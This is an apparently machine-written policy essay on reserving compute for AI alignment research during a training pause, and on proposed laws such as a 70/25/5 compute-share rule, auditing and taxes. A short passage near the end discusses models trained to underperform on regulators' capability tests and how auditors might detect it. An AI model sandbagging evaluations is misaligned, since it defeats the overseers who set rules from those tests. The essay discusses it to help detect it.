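| Total | 180 | 20 | 240 | 82 |

In the first week, safety researchers have only a few experiments ready for these chips, and engineers are still preparing the rest of the cluster. By the fourth week, the researchers are using nearly four times their normal compute. They can't use much more because people have to check the results. In the last week, they save their work and return the chips to the pretraining run.

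Over the whole pause, safety researchers get $180 million of chip time on top of their usual $82 million. Customers get $240 million of chip time, which brings in $480 million if each dollar of it earns $2 after selling costs. The company gives up $400 million it could have earned from the chips used by safety and outside researchers. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly $250 billion in cash Anthropic had available.

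The company also owes safety research $120 million of chip time. If it repays this evenly over the next six months, the researchers will have about a third more compute than normal to follow up on what they found in the pause. If short-term chips cost twice as much as chips on long contracts, using them to replace the repaid chip time would cost $240 million, which the revenue from customers would cover twice over.

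The debt to safety research encourages researchers to release chips when they run out of good projects. If they lost every chip they didn't use, they would have reason to fill the cluster with poor experiments. With the debt, they can pass chips to customers and get half of the time back later. The rate has to be less than one for one for the company to gain anything from serving waiting customers, but if it were close to zero, researchers would again have reason to run poor experiments.

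Managers could also weaken the rule. They could cut safety's ordinary compute during the pause and replace it with freed chips. If they cut half of the usual $82 million, the real gain would be $139 million instead of $180 million, so the rule protects the ordinary compute as well. They could also reject projects as not ready, so researchers and managers should agree on the test for readiness before the pause. An emergency might justify an exception, such as a hospital system needing capacity to deal with a cyberattack. The board or trust could approve that for a week, and the company would add the lost chip time to what it owes.

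If Anthropic extended the delay because it was not satisfied with its security by January, the weekly claims would continue. Safety researchers could take on longer experiments, and the company would still have promised customers nothing beyond the following week.

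## How the law could reserve compute for alignment

A company can drop its own rule for freed chips as easily as it adopted it, and while it keeps the rule, rivals can use their chips to win its customers. A law would bind all the companies. The most detailed proposal came from AI Futures Project in August 2026, soon after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. AI Futures Project worked out its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

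### Two minimums and a remainder

Under the proposal, AI companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers (the external-inference minimum) and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish (the transparent-safety minimum). That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the group wants the government to adjust them as it measures how fast models are improving.

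A high enough minimum for either inference or alignment research could slow AI development by itself, because each takes chips away from capability research. The group recommends combining them because the inference minimum lets companies keep earning and the alignment minimum supplies alignment researchers with chips. Requiring 100% inference would leave no chips for safety research, and the group sees it as a stopgap until the government has something better ready.

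### Publication in place of a regulator's judgement

Requiring companies to use a minimum amount of compute for safety research normally means somebody has to decide which research counts, which regulators would find difficult. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors mainly check whether the company published the work, an idea it credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring. A company that used the reserved chips to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and then have to share the method with competitors.

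Suppose a training method would be worth $100 million to a company as a secret but only $20 million once rivals have it, and the experiments to develop it use $30 million of chip time. The company would run the experiments if it could keep the results secret, but it would lose $10 million if it had to publish them.

But the law would require the company to spend that $30 million of chip time on some published project anyway. If its best safety experiment is worth $15 million to it, the training method, worth $20 million, is still the better choice. Requiring publication therefore weakens the incentive to do capability research without removing it, and if the company still does that research, every developer gets the improvement. The requirement deters least when rivals can't use the result, as with a method that works only on the company's own chips.

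This is a good reason to start small. The group suggests a first minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government could then revise the publication rules until the chips were producing safety results without much capability progress, and raise the minimum towards 25%. Anthropic already uses about 4% of its compute for safety, but it could have to add more than one percentage point to reach 5%, because only published work would count and it may not publish all of its safety research.

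If safety researchers had to publish all their code, a company would keep its best models and production software out of their experiments, and they would study systems that matter less. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was still published.

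AI Futures Project considers a more conventional rule nearly as good. Auditors would judge whether the work was safety research and estimate how much its findings could improve the company's main models. The government would then set the minimum based on that estimate. This would protect trade secrets better than publication would, but it relies on auditors' judgement, which publication is meant to avoid.

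A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating chip time to nonprofits that work on AI safety. This helps if its own researchers have run out of good experiments. The law would need to count donations in chip-hours, because credits use much less chip time than their face value suggests.

### A company with 100 units of compute

The table applies both rules to a company that starts with Anthropic's approximate split.

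| Use | Before | 70/25/5 rule | Change | 100% inference rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving, paid and free | 34 | 70 | +36 | 100 |
| Safety research | 4 | 25 | +21 | 0 |
| Other research | 62 | 5 | –57 | 0 |

The starting point combines Anthropic's estimated spending split for the first half of 2026 with safety's 6% share of its research compute in one week of July. Spending is only a rough guide to chip use, and a single week may not be typical.

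Customers receive 63% of the compute that leaves other research, even though the rule looks generous to safety. Serving would roughly double, and customers may not want that much. If they took only 60 units, the company could give the rest away to free users or leave chips idle. If it left chips idle, those 60 units would have to be 70% of the compute in use, so the company could run only about 86 units in total and safety would get 21 instead of 25. Weak demand would then reduce safety research, which makes little sense. Setting the safety minimum as a share of all the company's chips, running or idle, would avoid this.

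The rule also leaves no obvious room for idle chips or for the programs that check for misuse. In an illustrative breakdown by Dean and Larsen, 7% of a company's compute is idle because of spare machines, faults and new equipment, and misuse checks take 4 units of compute for every 21 units of serving. At that ratio, 70 units of serving would need about 13 units of checks. The two minimums, the idle chips and the checks would then total 115 units, but the company has only 100.

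Counting the misuse checks as safety research would use more than half of the 25 units, and the company could hardly publish its customers' conversations. Counting them as part of serving seems more sensible. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes in AI laws, and that accounting standards should not discourage companies from reducing risks. A company that had to take its misuse checks out of the last 5 units would have a strong reason to check less.

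How much of the compute freed by a training pause would have to go to safety depends heavily on when the minimum takes effect. If the paused run would have used 25 units and a 25% safety minimum took effect the same day, the company would have to move 21 of those units to safety work. With a 5% minimum, it would have to move one. If the company had already been meeting the minimum before the pause, the law would not require it to move any. A legislature that wanted to reserve freed compute for safety would need a minimum that rises when a large run stops.

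### How much capability research would slow

AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to project the effect of the 70/25/5 rule, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that companies would use the remaining 5% of compute for capability research, and it added another 5% to account for the side effects of safety research. In this projection, the rule slows capability progress about as much as a 90% external-inference minimum would.

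The group concludes that the rule would gain much more time for safety work, but mostly while models are still relatively weak and the time is less useful. It also proposes banning the use of any model less than nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress less at first and more towards the end. These results depend on the group's estimates of how fast AI will improve, which its members disagree about.

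In the 100-unit example, capability research falls from 62 units to an effective 10, about a sixth of its earlier level. But the rule limits it to a share of total compute, and that total grows as companies buy more chips. Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier. If its compute grew at that rate, 10% of the total would equal the original 62 units after about 16 months. A limit on the number of chip-hours wouldn't loosen this way, though regulators would have to revise it as chips became faster.

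### Checking the shares

The group wants auditors to have roughly the access of a privileged employee, so they can check whether the chips a company reports as serving customers are doing so. It thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

Dean and Larsen describe the records that auditors would need. The company would log each job's owner, chip type and running time. For inference, it would also record which model ran and whether the output went into training. It would convert usage of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

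If a tenth of the compute in that category were really doing capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen do not think these records would be reliable enough by themselves, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 5% for capability research could really be using 11%. That error is tolerable if the law allows 20% for capability research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, but it is larger than the entire 5% allowed under the 70/25/5 rule.

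Auditors also need a legal right of access. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposal pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to constrain training. Another reader replied that banks cannot refuse their examiners, because the law guarantees access. The lack of such a guarantee seems to be the most important gap in the proposal, and a legislature could close it without settling any of the technical questions.

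Who pays the auditors also matters. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising California's governor recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The panel also wanted to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know how a company used its chips and have less to lose by saying so.

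Hardware checks could reduce the need for trust. A network tap observes the data passing between machines. Pretraining produces far more of this traffic than serving does, so a tap could help reveal a large training run on machines that are supposed to be serving customers. It couldn't distinguish training for an alignment experiment from training for the next product, and a badly designed tap might expose users' data. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough within the United States and sees hardware checks mainly as preparation for agreements between countries.

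### Ways around the minimums

The allowance for capability research is so small compared with the two minimums that a little cheating could greatly increase that research. A company that secretly used five of its 25 safety units for capability research would double the amount it does. To hide this, it could publish a dull result and ask the auditor to withhold the code containing the useful improvement. The auditor would need enough expertise to notice.

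The 70 units for customers leave more room for evasion. If an outside firm used 7 of them to generate training data and sold the data back to the company, the company would more than double its capability effort while appearing to serve a customer. Dean and Larsen list compute outside the company and misclassified capability research among the loopholes that worry them most. A law would therefore have to ban such purchases and cover a company's affiliates and suppliers as well as the chips it rents in its own name.

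A company might also meet the safety minimum with work of little value, such as running the same evaluation a million times. Publication would let outsiders see the waste but would not stop it. Requiring companies to donate part of the minimum to independent researchers would help, because those researchers have no reason to waste the chips.

Stockpiling is harder to prevent because it happens before the rule takes effect. A company that spent all of the 62 units of compute it uses for other research on producing training data for one month would use as much compute as its 5-unit allowance provides in a year. A law that gives 18 months' notice would leave plenty of time for this. Legislators could start the record-keeping on the day the law passes and limit the use of data that companies generate after that date.

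Finally, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests that regulators use to adjust the minimums. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

### Taxes, subsidies and public purchase

Governments could also pay for safety compute, or tax competing uses of the same chips. AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies as options but doesn't work out the details. IFP, the policy institute behind Fist, Khan and colleagues' recommendations, would use incentives to shift resources as they recommend.

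A tax on capability research would move chips mostly into serving, which earns more than safety work. To help alignment, the government would have to spend the proceeds on it. At Anthropic's first-half rate, the 62 units of other research cost about $1.3 billion every six weeks. A 5% tax would raise $64 million, enough to pay for three units of chip time. Paying for all 21 units that the 70/25/5 rule adds to safety would take a tax of about 34%, and the rate would have to rise once the company cut its research to avoid the tax.

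A subsidy makes safety research more attractive to the company. Suppose serving earns $2 for each dollar of chip time and doubling safety compute for six weeks is worth $200 million to the company. Under the simple model used earlier to divide the freed chips, the company would use about $144 million of chip time for safety. If the government paid $1 for every dollar of chip time used for safety, the company would use about $288 million. The government would pay $288 million for an increase of $144 million, and would still need publication or an auditor to make sure the work was about safety.

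The government could instead buy freed chip time and give it to researchers it chooses. This suits a temporary pause, since the government would not have to build a data centre it needs for only a few weeks. But the company would want at least what customers would pay. At $2 for each dollar of chip time, 21 units would cost taxpayers about $870 million for six weeks. The safety minimum provides the same chips without public money, because the company and its shareholders give up the revenue.

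California already plans a public computing service, CalCompute, to widen access to AI in general. The governor's panel suggested paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. A 20% surcharge on a company that paid $50 million a year in fees would raise $10 million, enough at cost for about half a unit for six weeks. A surcharge on such a small base could pay for some useful academic research but would not replace a safety minimum.

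### Limits on risk instead of compute

Anthropic wants the law to regulate dangerous models and let companies decide how to divide their chips. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block models that failed.

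Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also require tests, published safety plans and regular outside reviews. None of this would reserve chips for alignment, so a company could comply fully and still use its freed compute to serve customers.

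AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best system if the government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the law might cap existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) at 1% a month. A company near the cap would have reason to use spare chips for monitoring or for safer training methods that need more compute. As the group acknowledges, the company would have less reason to fund alignment research that might help only several models later. A safety minimum supports that research directly.

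A minimum is also harder to abuse. Risk estimates depend on judgement, so a government could skew them to punish a company it disliked, while a fixed share is the same for every company. But this also means that a careful developer would have to reserve as large a share of its chips as a reckless one.

### What legislators have done

None of the main US laws on frontier AI appears to require developers to reserve a share of their compute for safety. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes developers' duties in California, New York and Illinois, which include publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Illinois also requires annual independent audits.

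The Frontier AI Safety Act, a bill by California state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, comes closest to reserving compute for alignment. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report it publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). "Research" could mean chips, money or staff, and a minimum based on research compute would shrink during a pause, unlike one based on total compute.

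California may also limit the chips that companies use for automated research. The state's November 18 recommendations include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report quarterly how they divide their compute, and that the state could cap the share going to AI systems doing AI research.

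The quarterly reports would provide much of the information needed for a safety minimum. The cap alone would not help alignment researchers, because a company could move all the affected chips to customers. The cap could even hurt these researchers if the state counted AI agents doing alignment research towards it. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he listed the parts of the plan he welcomed. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses passed it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session.

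The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so CAISI could presumably restrict training compute, but the quoted wording does not mention reserving chips for safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the Act the strongest of three serious bills, but warn that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

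Another group of senators has discussed requiring AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

AI Futures Project wrote that the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A reader objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industrial production, but it is meant to make factories produce more, and courts might reject its use to make data centres do less training. The reader expected a new law and its detailed rules to take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both sides are right, one about ordinary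 legislation and the other about emergencies, which is an argument for having a bill ready before an emergency.

Brendan McCord, a critic of the open letter, objected that AI progress has no stable thing for a law to regulate, because it can shift between compute, data and algorithms, so officials would end up relying on discretion and secret evidence. MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* also reports Brad Carson's reply that compute thresholds are adaptable stand-ins, like the measures of uranium enrichment used in nuclear agreements. Chip-hours are about as stable a measure as AI regulators can get. McCord's objection applies more strongly to the labels "safety" and "external", where companies would find most of the loopholes.

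### If rivals abroad keep training

Some readers of the proposal thought it would let China take the lead in AI. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are 4 to 8 months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped completely and left it no new models to distil. On those figures, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came too close. China might also choose to slow down, and American companies could use the time to make their models harder to steal.

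These estimates are uncertain. The objection is serious against a rule that holds capability research to 5% for years, but much weaker against a safety minimum during a pause, because the company has already stopped the training run and its lead depends mainly on how long the run stays stopped. Moving 21 units from customers to alignment research reduces revenue but barely changes how quickly foreign developers catch up.

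Publication is the exception, because foreign developers can read the results. If published safety research advanced capabilities as much as the group assumes, Chinese companies would get some of the benefit. The group therefore proposes publishing only safety research under a domestic rule and leaving full publication of AI research to an international agreement. The permitted redactions would keep some of the most useful code private, and American companies should want their Chinese rivals to have methods that stop models from deceiving their developers.
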